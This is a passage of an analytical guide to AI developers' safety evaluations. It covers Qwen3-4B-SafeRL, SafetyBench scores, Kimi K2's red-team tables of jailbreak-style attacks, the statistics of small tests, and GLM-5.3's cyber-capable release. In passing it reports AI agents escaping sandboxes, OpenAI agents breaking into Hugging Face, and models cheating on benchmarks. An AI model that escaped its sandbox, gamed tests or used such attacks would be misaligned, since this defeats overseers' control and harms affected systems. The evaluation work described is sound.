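| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Safe answers, Qwen3 judge | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 |
| Safe answers, WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| Wins against GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Mathematics (AIME25) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
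| **With thinking** | | | |
| Safe answers, Qwen3 judge | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe answers, WildGuard | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Wins against GPT-4.1 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME25) | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

Alibaba released the hybrid version as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Both judges rated it much safer than the original, but their estimates of the remaining harm differed. With thinking turned off, 1.9% of the model's answers were unsafe according to WildGuard and 13.5% according to the Qwen3 judge. Alibaba's summary cites WildGuard's more favorable figures.

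The hybrid reward clearly prevented blanket refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't specify whether the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts or only the harmless ones. If it covers all of them, the model must have answered most harmful requests safely without refusing, as the reward encourages.

The effect on ability was mixed. The model won more comparisons against GPT-4.1, but its science score in thinking mode fell by almost five points. The table has no margins of error, so some smaller changes may be due to chance. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

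Even with these gaps, this is much better evidence than a list of criteria. Alibaba tested the same model before and after the training and released the trained version, so others can rerun the test to check the figures.

### Which version people download

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a separate download from Qwen3-4B. Someone who downloads plain Qwen3-4B gets the model in the "Before" column, which gave unsafe answers to between a third and a little over half of the test prompts, depending on the judge and the mode. Both models run the same way in the same software, so switching is easy for anyone who knows the safer one exists.

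Most people probably choose the standard version, since it has the simpler name and general guides to Qwen3 are likely to recommend it. Readers can roughly check this by comparing the download counts on the two models' Hugging Face pages, though other people also publish modified copies of popular models, and those are counted separately.

Download counts are even less useful for Qwen3Guard, because a company might download it once and filter millions of conversations with it, while a researcher might download it for a single experiment. A high count also would not show how many people who run Qwen models at home have added the guard.

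The SafeRL results also cover only one small model, and they don't show whether Alibaba used the same reward on larger or later ones.

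## Reading content-safety scores and red-team results

Alibaba compared Qwen3-4B-SafeRL with an earlier version of the same model. Developers often publish tables that instead compare their model's safety scores with those of rivals. The technical reports for Qwen2, GLM-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 each contain one. These tables date from 2024 and 2025 and cover models that have long had successors, so they are not a guide to the current flagships. They are still useful for practice, because the same checks apply to any newer table found with the search steps described earlier.

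### Qwen2's harmful answers

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the percentage of harmful answers from three models, so lower is better. Alibaba tested the models in several languages with risky prompts on four topics, choosing prompts that tend to get past a model's refusals.

| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |
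| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |

Alibaba concludes that Qwen2 did better than GPT-4 and much better than Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The lead over Mixtral is large, but the lead over GPT-4 is less than one percentage point on every topic, and Alibaba does not give the number of prompts. It admits that pornography needs more work. Qwen2 gave a harmful answer to more than a fifth of those prompts, which is a poor result even though GPT-4 did about as badly.

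Alibaba also doesn't say who judged the answers or which languages it used. The safety table combines all languages into one figure per topic, so a weakness in one language could go unnoticed. Elsewhere in the report, Alibaba scores the general quality of Qwen2's answers separately in each of ten languages. It ran the safety tests only on the largest Qwen2 model, which has 72 billion parameters, although the smallest has half a billion.

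### How SafetyBench works

Zhipu instead relies on *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a multiple-choice test of 11,435 questions in both Chinese and English. Each question has one correct answer. Most of the team came from Tsinghua University, and the others came from Peking University, Northwest Minzu University and China Mobile's research institute.

The questions fall into seven categories: offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. They don't cover politically sensitive topics, because the right answer might differ between Chinese and English contexts.

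Some questions came from existing datasets and others from exams, including Chinese middle-school papers on health, morality and law. ChatGPT wrote about 3,500 more, which people checked. This gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 an advantage. It scored 7 to 13 points higher on ChatGPT's questions than on other questions in the same categories, while GPT-4 scored only 2 to 4 points higher. The team translated the questions with Baidu's translation service because ChatGPT sometimes refused to translate a question or turned an unsafe option into a safe one.

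A program identifies the option the model chose, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the program can't identify a single choice, it picks one at random, which happened for less than 1% of questions. A model that guessed on every question would score about 37%.

### Choosing a safe answer and refusing a harmful request

A model that picks the safe option in a multiple-choice question can tell which option is safe, but it won't necessarily refuse when a user asks for the unsafe one. For example, a model may well answer that nobody should explain to a stranger how to open a neighbour's front door, yet it may explain the method when the stranger asks for it.

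Much of SafetyBench also tests common sense rather than how a model handles misuse. In one question, the model must pick out the safe ways to stop food drying out in a microwave from a list. A model that gets this wrong could give someone bad advice, but its answer is weak evidence of how it would handle a request from a fraudster.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their scores predict what a model writes. They took 70 hard Chinese questions, ten from each category, and turned each into two ordinary requests. In the microwave example, one request lists the same ideas and asks which are good, while the other only asks what to do. Six models answered, and the team judged whether each answer was safe.

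Models that did better on the multiple-choice questions also wrote safer answers. The correlation was 0.99 for the requests that listed ideas and 0.91 for the open ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4 got 79% of the multiple-choice questions right and answered 91% of the open requests safely. The weakest model, Baichuan-chat-13B, got 23% right and answered 76% safely.

This is real evidence, but it comes from only six models, ranging from poor to good. The correlation may not hold among models with nearly equal scores, as most of the recent ones have. Zhang and colleagues also note that SafetyBench has no adversarial prompts, so their experiment can't show whether a high score predicts refusals when a user tries hard to get a harmful answer.

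### The GLM scores

*ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates GLM-4 on the Chinese subset of SafetyBench. The subset has 2,100 questions, 300 from each category, and omits questions with highly sensitive keywords, which some companies' services block. A year later, Zhipu published a table in *GLM-4.5* showing the percentage of SafetyBench questions that GLM-4.5 and six other models answered correctly.

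| Model | Overall | Illegal activities | Unfairness and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 report** | | | |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 89.7 | 93.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 88.1 | 92.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.9 | 91.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.5 | 91.7 | 66.0 |
| GLM-4 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 66.0 |
| **2025 report** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 91.7 | 78.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 71.3 |
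| GLM-4.5 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.8 | 90.7 | 72.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 87.8 | 90.3 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 73.7 |

Zhipu deserves some credit for publishing the 2024 table, in which its own model comes last. But GLM-4 and GPT-4 may not have been tested in the same way. GPT-4's overall score and all seven of its category scores are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had already published for the same subset, so Zhipu probably copied them. Zhang and colleagues had shown GPT-4 five worked examples before each question. Zeng and colleagues do not mention whether GLM-4 was shown any.

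In 2025, Zhipu described SafetyBench as a test of 11,435 questions in two languages, but it probably used the smaller Chinese version of 2,100 questions again. Of the 49 category scores it printed, 48 end in .0, .3 or .7. Scores have these endings when a category has 300 questions, because each question is worth a third of a point. A larger set would produce other endings too. If Zhipu did use the smaller version, chance alone could move a score near 90 by about 1.3 points either way. In that case, the top four models in the 2025 table are too close to rank, but DeepSeek-R1 is clearly behind them.

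Zhipu writes that GLM-4.5 does well at "preventing responses related to Illegal Activities", but SafetyBench does not measure that. Zeng and colleagues had described the same category more accurately as basic knowledge of law. Low scores can also have a harmless cause. Zhang and colleagues found that some of GPT-4's mistakes on unfairness and bias came from not understanding a slang term or a reference to a local news story.

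The developer was not independent of the test either. Four of SafetyBench's ten authors, including the senior researchers Jie Tang and Minlie Huang, are also listed as GLM-4 developers. This overlap is a reason to check the scores rather than dismiss them, since the questions are public and anyone can rerun the test on a model with open weights.

Zeng and colleagues also mention a red team that constantly tries to get unsafe answers out of GLM-4. Zhipu has people correct those answers and uses the corrected answers for further training. The report includes no figures on how often the red team succeeded before or after that training.

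### How much a small test can show

A score of zero harmful answers means little without the number of prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of all prompts of some kind, the chance that *n* such prompts produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time.

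With 50 prompts, the bound is about 6%, because 0.94 to the 50th power is roughly 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a good approximation, but it overestimates the bound for very small tests.

| Prompts, none with a harmful answer | Highest plausible rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 66 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

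Even 0.3% may be too high for some purposes. If a million people made such requests, 3,000 could get a harmful answer. Someone who tried a thousand times, with an independent 0.3% chance each time, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qwen2's score of 0.00 on illegal behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts Alibaba used. The true rate could be as high as 6% if it used 50 prompts, but no more than about 0.3% if it used 1,000.

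Detecting small gaps between models takes even more prompts. If the two models' results were independent, Alibaba would have needed about 2,200 fraud prompts for Qwen2's lead over GPT-4 to be statistically significant, and about 26,000 pornography prompts for its lead in that category. Fewer might be enough if both models tend to fail on the same prompts, but Alibaba doesn't publish the results for individual prompts that would show whether they do.

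All these calculations assume that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send. Fifty rewordings of one question provide closer to one prompt's worth of evidence than fifty.

### Other things to check

The choice of judge can affect a safety score more than the choice of model. In *Aya Model* (2024), the report on an open multilingual model, both people and GPT-4 judged answers to harmful prompts. GPT-4 consistently estimated the share of harmful answers to be 7 to 8 percentage points lower than people did. If a judge is equally lenient with every model, the ranking can stay the same, but all the models look safer. A score based on human judgments in one report therefore can't be compared with a score based on a model's judgments in another.

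A table should also name the exact version of each comparison model. Zeng and colleagues' scores for three versions of GPT-4 span almost two points, but the *Qwen2 Technical Report* identifies the model only as "GPT-4". The choice of comparison models also matters, because almost any model looks safe when compared with an unsafe one.

Models' safety rankings can reverse when the prompts are in a different language. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) had three people judge six models' answers to 939 English prompts. LLaMA-2, from the American company Meta, gave the fewest harmful answers, 3, and ChatGLM2, an ancestor of GLM-4, gave the most, 85. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) put about 3,000 Chinese questions to five models. This time LLaMA-2 gave the most harmful answers, 128, while Alibaba's Qwen gave the fewest, 46, and a ChatGLM model ranked third.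 Either ranking alone would give a misleading picture of LLaMA-2. The questions also differed between the studies, and the model versions may have too, so language may not fully explain the reversal.

Safety scores can also differ between European languages. In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 95.6 for safety on privacy prompts in French and Italian, but 83.4 in German. The 72-billion-parameter version scored at least 99.7 in all five languages tested. A good result for the largest model in a family may therefore not hold for a smaller one.

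Many recent models can answer with or without thinking, and the setting can affect safety, as it did for Qwen3-4B. GLM-4.5 has both modes, but Zhipu doesn't specify which one it used for SafetyBench.

A good safety score is worth much less if the model achieves it by over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Alibaba counted a rejection as the safe response in its Qwen2 test, so a model that refused every message would have received a perfect score of zero. A better test pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks similar. The Chinese dataset does this, for example by pairing a question about catching wild animals for illegal trade with a harmless variant that a model should answer.

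Finally, a test may cover only conversation, but many people now use models as agents that browse the web, run programs and send messages. An agent might delete the wrong files or obey an instruction hidden in a web page. Neither SafetyBench nor Alibaba's test of Qwen2 covers these risks.

### Kimi K2's red-team results

*Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot, has the most detailed of the four tables. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates adversarial prompts and analyses the answers. Moonshot chose topics in five groups and tested each topic with a plain request and four kinds of attack. Broadly, the attacks encode the text, plant extra instructions in it, reword it repeatedly or lead up to the request gradually over a conversation. The results are percentages, and higher is better.

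| Topics | Plain request | Encoded text | Planted instructions | Repeated rewording | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 98.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Crime | 100 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Security | 77.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

Moonshot ran the same tests on three other open-weight models. These are the results for crime:

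| Crime topics | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Encoded text | 97.0 | 89.4 | 84.8 | 98.5 |
| Planted instructions | 75.8 | 91.7 | 69.7 | 98.5 |
| Repeated rewording | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Gradual approach | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |

Moonshot made three prompts for each combination of topic and attack, or six where Promptfoo supported both English and Chinese. Each Crime percentage is therefore based on at most 66 prompts (11 topics), and each Privacy percentage on at most 30 (five topics).

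Some of the percentages don't fit that design. On privacy with planted instructions, K2 passed 88.33% of the time, which matches 53 passes out of 60 but no whole number of passes out of 30 or fewer. Moonshot had people review the answers in several rounds, so it may have counted each answer twice, which would not make the test any larger, or it may have used more prompts than it describes.

K2 passed 38 of the 66 crime prompts under repeated rewording, or 57.6%, and its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 69%. DeepSeek-V3 passed only 14, and its plausible range of 13% to 33% doesn't overlap with K2's, so K2 probably resisted this attack better. Qwen3 passed 35, and the difference of three from K2 could easily be luck. Against planted instructions, Qwen3 did better than K2, and the gap is large enough to trust.

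Moonshot highlights K2's best result against the other models, on harmful content with repeated rewording, where K2 passed 92% and no rival passed more than 75%. Across all 25 combinations of topic group and attack, Qwen3 scored higher than K2 in 14, lower in 8 and the same in 3. The unweighted averages are 89% for Qwen3, 84% for K2 and 81% for both DeepSeek models.

The topic groups combine very different risks. "Crime" includes chemical and biological weapons but also copyright violations, and "misinformation" includes endorsing a competitor's products, which is a risk more to a company's reputation than to anyone's safety. Moonshot doesn't give results for individual topics. At most six prompts per attack concerned chemical and biological weapons, and even if K2 refused all six, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 39%.

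Some of the passes are also hard to interpret. Moonshot notes that repeated changes can garble a prompt until the answer is no longer meaningful. This may be why DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% on harmful content with planted instructions but 90% with plain requests. Moonshot takes the near-perfect scores on encoded text as a sign that encoding had little effect on the models' robustness, but a model that failed to decode the request would also pass.

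The human review is a strength. A single reviewer judged all the cases in each test set, which keeps the standard consistent, although Moonshot admits some subjectivity remains. Moonshot does not report how often a second reviewer would have agreed, or whether reviewers knew which model wrote each answer.

The three models compared with K2 on safety are all open-weight. The capability tables also include Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, so K2 can be compared with them on mathematics but not on safety. Moonshot ran the capability tests in non-thinking mode, but its safety tests include DeepSeek-R1, which is built to reason before answering, and it doesn't say which mode it used for Qwen3. The safety results combine English and Chinese. Moonshot didn't report a measure of over-refusal, so Qwen3's lead might partly reflect refusing too much.

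The most awkward gap is the lack of proper tests with tools. Moonshot presents K2 as a model for agents and trained it heavily to use tools, but its Promptfoo test treated K2 as an ordinary chatbot. Moonshot writes that the Promptfoo topics involving tools suit agents better and may have limited relevance to this test.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the table, which shows that K2's refusals were not a reliable barrier, even though the samples are too small to make the rates precise. K2 passed at least 97% of the tests that used plain requests in every group except security, where it failed more than a fifth. Persistent attackers succeeded much more often. On crime, they got past K2 more than 40% of the time by rewording a request or working up to it gradually.

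### The case for and against such tables

Content-safety tests are cheap. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* reports a cost of about $500 for GPT-4 to judge 15,000 answers, or roughly three cents each. SafetyBench doesn't need a judge model. At that price, a developer can repeat a test after every round of training and notice if a new version has become less safe.

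A fixed set of questions also allows fair comparisons if every model is tested in the same way. In Zhipu's table, for example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5, while six other models scored between 87 and 91. A company planning to offer K2 to the public could see from the K2 results that it also needed a guard model.

The easier tests stop being informative once every good model does well. GPT-4 scored 89.7 on SafetyBench's Chinese subset in 2023, and the best models in Zhipu's 2025 table scored 90.5. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that their test was hard enough because 22 of the 25 models they tried scored below 80, but all seven models in the 2025 table scored above 83.

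The realistic maximum score is also below 100. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 questions on which GPT-4 had agreed with the answer key and found that 3 were faulty. They decided not to recheck the other questions where GPT-4 and the key agreed, so some wrong answers probably remain in the key, and a model could lose points for answering those questions correctly.

Public tests can also leak into training data by accident. SafetyBench took many questions from exams and datasets that were already online, where a developer's web crawler could find them. For Qwen2, Alibaba removed training text that shared long passages with test questions, then recalculated the scores without any questions that still overlapped. It published the results for nine tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not for its safety test.

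With safety, it is also harder to distinguish proper training from teaching to the test, because developers are supposed to train models on harmful prompts, and these often resemble the ones in benchmarks. Testing a model on prompts the developer has never seen is the best way to find out whether it learned to handle harmful prompts in general or only specific ones.

The most serious objection is that the scores have little to do with severe harm. An average counts a refusal to write insults as much as a refusal to help with a weapon, and most tests include far more prompts of the first kind. Developers could fix part of this with little effort by using more prompts on the worst topics and publishing those results separately. If a model gave no harmful answers to 300 varied prompts about biological weapons, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would fall from 39% to 1%, though the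 test would still measure only the model's refusals.

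## Checking whether dangerous capabilities were tested

A refusal score doesn't show what a model could do if it stopped refusing. To measure that, a developer has to give the model a hard task, help it do its best and compare the result with a baseline. Readers need to check for all three, because a score alone can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### What a usable evaluation reports

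An outsider needs seven pieces of information to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. The table shows them for an imaginary test of whether a model helps burglars.

| Element | Question to ask | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who could do what harm? | Untrained people could open locked front doors |
| Task | What did the testers set? | Volunteers have an hour to pick a common lock |
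| Effort to draw out full ability | Did the model get its best chance? | Testers removed the model's refusals and let it see photos of the lock |
| Baseline | Compared with what? | A second group has only a search engine |
| Threshold | What result would lead to action? | The developer promised in advance to act if the model doubled the success rate |
| Result | What happened? | 5 of 20 people succeeded with the search engine and 11 of 20 with the model |
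| Decision | What did the developer do? | It held back the weights and repeated the test with more people |

Without the search-engine group, 11 successes out of 20 might only mean that the lock was easy. If the developer didn't set a threshold beforehand, it could choose one that the model had missed after seeing the result. With only 20 people in each group, the difference could also be luck, so the test is worth repeating.

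Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability. It matters most when a score is low, because the model may have refused, run out of time or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. A high score needs less justification, since a model rarely writes a working attack by accident. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to call its model harmless than to warn that it is dangerous.

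Elicitation for an open-weight model should include some extra training on the dangerous task. People who download the weights can do that training, so testing only the released version may underestimate how capable the model could become at that task.

The baseline can be people or another model. Comparing the model with people shows how much it helps someone who wants to do harm, while comparing it with another model shows which is more capable. The second comparison is useful mainly if readers already know what the other model can do.

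### Which threats the developers address

Of the threats that most worry safety researchers, these four companies give cyberattacks by far the most attention. Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published scores for hacking ability. For Alibaba, there is only the press account of Qwen4-Max's safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse, though other developers have tested Alibaba's models for hacking ability.

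The closest thing to a test of biological and chemical weapons capability is a handful of prompts in Moonshot's refusal test of Kimi K2. A capability test might instead measure whether a model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5 and MiniMax's report on MiniMax-01 discuss safety but give no results for weapons knowledge.

Autonomy covers harm that a model might do while acting on its own. MiniMax's account of M4 escaping its sandbox belongs here, but it describes one incident, so readers can't tell from it how often M4 would escape again. Many researchers also count the ability to do AI research as a danger, because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of models more powerful than anyone is ready for.

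The developers do publish scores for AI research, but they present them as achievements. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can improve another model by training it. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 in Z.ai's test and Kimi K3 scored 36.6 in Moonshot's, while Moonshot measured 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In K3's launch post, Moonshot AI also writes that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in development. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on AI chips, so K3 was contributing to its own development. To assess the risk, a reader would also want to know how much this sped up the work and at what point Moonshot would consider this kind of contribution dangerous.

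The fourth threat is deception, such as a model hiding its abilities during a test or covering up a failed task. Z.ai comes closest to addressing this when it describes how it stopped GLM-5.3 from cheating on benchmarks. In its tests of hacking ability, it let the model reach only a few essential websites. For CyberGym, it also removed each project's history files, where a model might find the fix for the flaw. These steps make the scores more trustworthy, but Z.ai doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 tried to cheat, which would be useful evidence about deception. Z.ai may well have that figure, since it used a language model to check for forbidden shortcuts in some of its other tests.

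### Kimi K3's hidden cybersecurity tasks

A benchmark with a harmless name can also test hazardous skills. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 include Kimi Code Bench 2.0, the company's own coding test. The launch post lists it under coding, with a footnote that covers only the settings and software used to run each model. In the model card, Moonshot adds that the benchmark includes "cybersecurity and safety-related tasks", which the launch post doesn't mention.

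Moonshot mentions these tasks to explain how often rival models declined them. There were 80 tasks in total.

| Model | Score | Declined or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 76.9 | 1 refusal, 13 fallbacks |
| Kimi K3 | 72.9 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 3 refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.8 | 10 refusals, linked to its cyber guard |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.2 | Not given |

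A fallback happens when Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy and the software passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The table includes the figures because they affect the ranking, but readers can also learn something from them about Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards.

K3's whole lead over GPT-5.6 Sol might come from Sol's refusals. If each refused task scored zero, Sol averaged about 74 (64.8 × 80 ÷ 70) on the 70 tasks it attempted. Moonshot doesn't say how it scored refusals or what K3 scored on those 70 tasks, so this is a guess.

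How many of the 80 tasks K3 itself declined would matter most for safety. It may have declined very few. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that when the American and British governments tested K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits.

The score of 72.9 doesn't show how good K3 is at hacking either. Moonshot doesn't say how K3 scored on the cybersecurity tasks alone, how many there were, or whether they involve attacking or defending systems.

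Moonshot AI's 47-page K3 technical report may describe a fuller test. Its abstract, posted by a Hugging Face user, covers architecture, training and performance but doesn't mention safety or hacking. Third-party study notes on the report list a "cyber-capability evaluation" among K3's results. The list doesn't give the task, the score or the tester, so it is only a reason to search the report for "cyber".

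Anyone who finds the passage should first check whether it describes Moonshot's own test or someone else's, since several outside groups have tested K3. For example, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers tests that Irregular, a security company, ran on a copy of the model. A passage describing an outside test would show that Moonshot knew of the risk, but not that it had measured the risk itself.

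### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without releasing its weights, which it promised to publish "soon in two weeks" (SemiAnalysis, 2026). The company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

It is a little unclear how far Z.ai intended this. In the *GLM-5.3* model card, it calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai had also trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles the two accounts by explaining that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them. A developer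 that trains a model to find flaws should expect some improvement in attacks too, and could plan to measure it from the start.

The delay applied only to the weights. Customers could buy access to GLM-5.3 from the first day through Z.ai's API, coding subscription and coding software. The most sensitive cyber functions were at first limited to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Axios's account, in which only selected security partners get access, could mislead readers into thinking nobody else could use the model.

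Z.ai also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate security work, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The two are hard to tell apart because a company testing its own defences may ask for the same exploit as a thief. On its own service, Z.ai can verify customers and cut off those who abuse the model, but it admitted on the social network X that it would lose this control once the weights were public.

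The weights are now on Hugging Face, where the model card shows about 410,000 downloads in the last month. Other people have published 37 compressed versions and three that they trained further. Z.ai couldn't withdraw all these copies if it later found a serious problem.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, while it was still withholding those of GLM-5.3. People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. GLM-5.3's scores don't show how much of its hacking ability Flash shares, so assessing Flash requires separate test results.

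### Was the delay a real precaution?

eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is a researcher at Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance in China.

Only Z.ai's reason for the delay was new. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and set a deadline of 27 July, 11 days later, for releasing its weights. It was using that time to settle technical details with the companies that would run the model. A wait of about two weeks is therefore close to normal for a large open-weight model, and some of Z.ai's delay might have happened anyway. Still, Z.ai accepted some downside by saying publicly that its model could be dangerous, and it made a promise that outsiders could check.

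OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more worried about what would happen after the delay. On 17 August he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Brockman has a commercial interest, because OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. OpenAI's own record was also poor that summer, since its agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Neither fact refutes his argument, because nobody can shut down every copy of a public file the way OpenAI can shut down its own agents.

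The best reply to Brockman is that defenders need these models too. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and rated more than 1,000 of them high or critical. It has offered to scan other open-source projects for their maintainers.

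Counts like these need checking, because a suspected flaw can turn out to be harmless. The Italian site noze.it, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, cites the CyberGym research paper, in which AI agents triggered 759 crashes and reviewers checking by hand confirmed only nine of them as previously unknown vulnerabilities. Z.ai's list may be much more reliable, but a more useful number is how many flaws the projects' maintainers have confirmed and fixed.

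Whether the release helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on the speed of those fixes. Reporting a flaw protects users only after a maintainer fixes it and they install the fix, which often takes more than two weeks. An attacker with the weights needs only one unpatched flaw. The delay gave defenders a head start, but probably a small one.

### What GLM-5.3's cyber scores measure

Of the three benchmarks Z.ai used, CyberGym produced the best headline result but is the least informative about danger. On this benchmark, which is based on known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for the leading Anthropic model and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead over Anthropic's model is about 10 tasks out of 1,507. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 only once on each task, and chance alone could move a score of this size by nearly two points either way. All eight models in the comparison scored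 between 77% and 85%, so CyberGym barely distinguishes them.

The two tests of exploitation separate the models much more clearly.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours (869 tasks) | 105 solved | 181 solved | 216 solved |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours (869 tasks) | 130 solved | 247 solved | 293 solved |

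On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the tasks in six hours and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34%. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's output speed, assuming 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 writes about as much in two hours as K3 does in six. The comparison is fair for an attacker with limited time, but the results partly depend on how fast companies serve the models. Someone with more time and their own hardware could run GLM-5.3 or K3 for longer.

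*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) explains that ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so this score doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 took over the browser in more than half of the tasks.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's comparison, but when the two governments ran it on the same 41 tasks, it never achieved the worst outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most useful number for judging GLM-5.3 would be how many times it ran arbitrary code, but the model card gives only its average score.

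Sources also disagree about which Anthropic model Z.ai compared with GLM-5.3. The model card labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attribute the same numbers to Claude Mythos 5. If the model was Fable 5 and its fallback worked as it did in Moonshot's tests, Opus 4.8 may have handled some of the tasks. The scores would then understate what Anthropic's best model can do and make Z.ai look closer to Anthropic than it is.

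### Applying the list to GLM-5.3

| Element | What Z.ai disclosed | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | People could misuse the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Partly; no particular attacker or target |
| Task | Three named benchmarks, with settings | Yes |
| Effort to draw out full ability | Highest reasoning setting, command-line tools, long time limits | Partly; nothing on refusals or extra training |
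| Baseline | GLM-5.2 and leading rival models | Yes for models; no comparison with people |
| Threshold | None in the model card | No |
| Result | Scores on all three benchmarks | Mostly; no margins of error or count of complete takeovers |
| Decision | Delay, restricted cyber functions, then release | Partly; no explanation of why release was safe |

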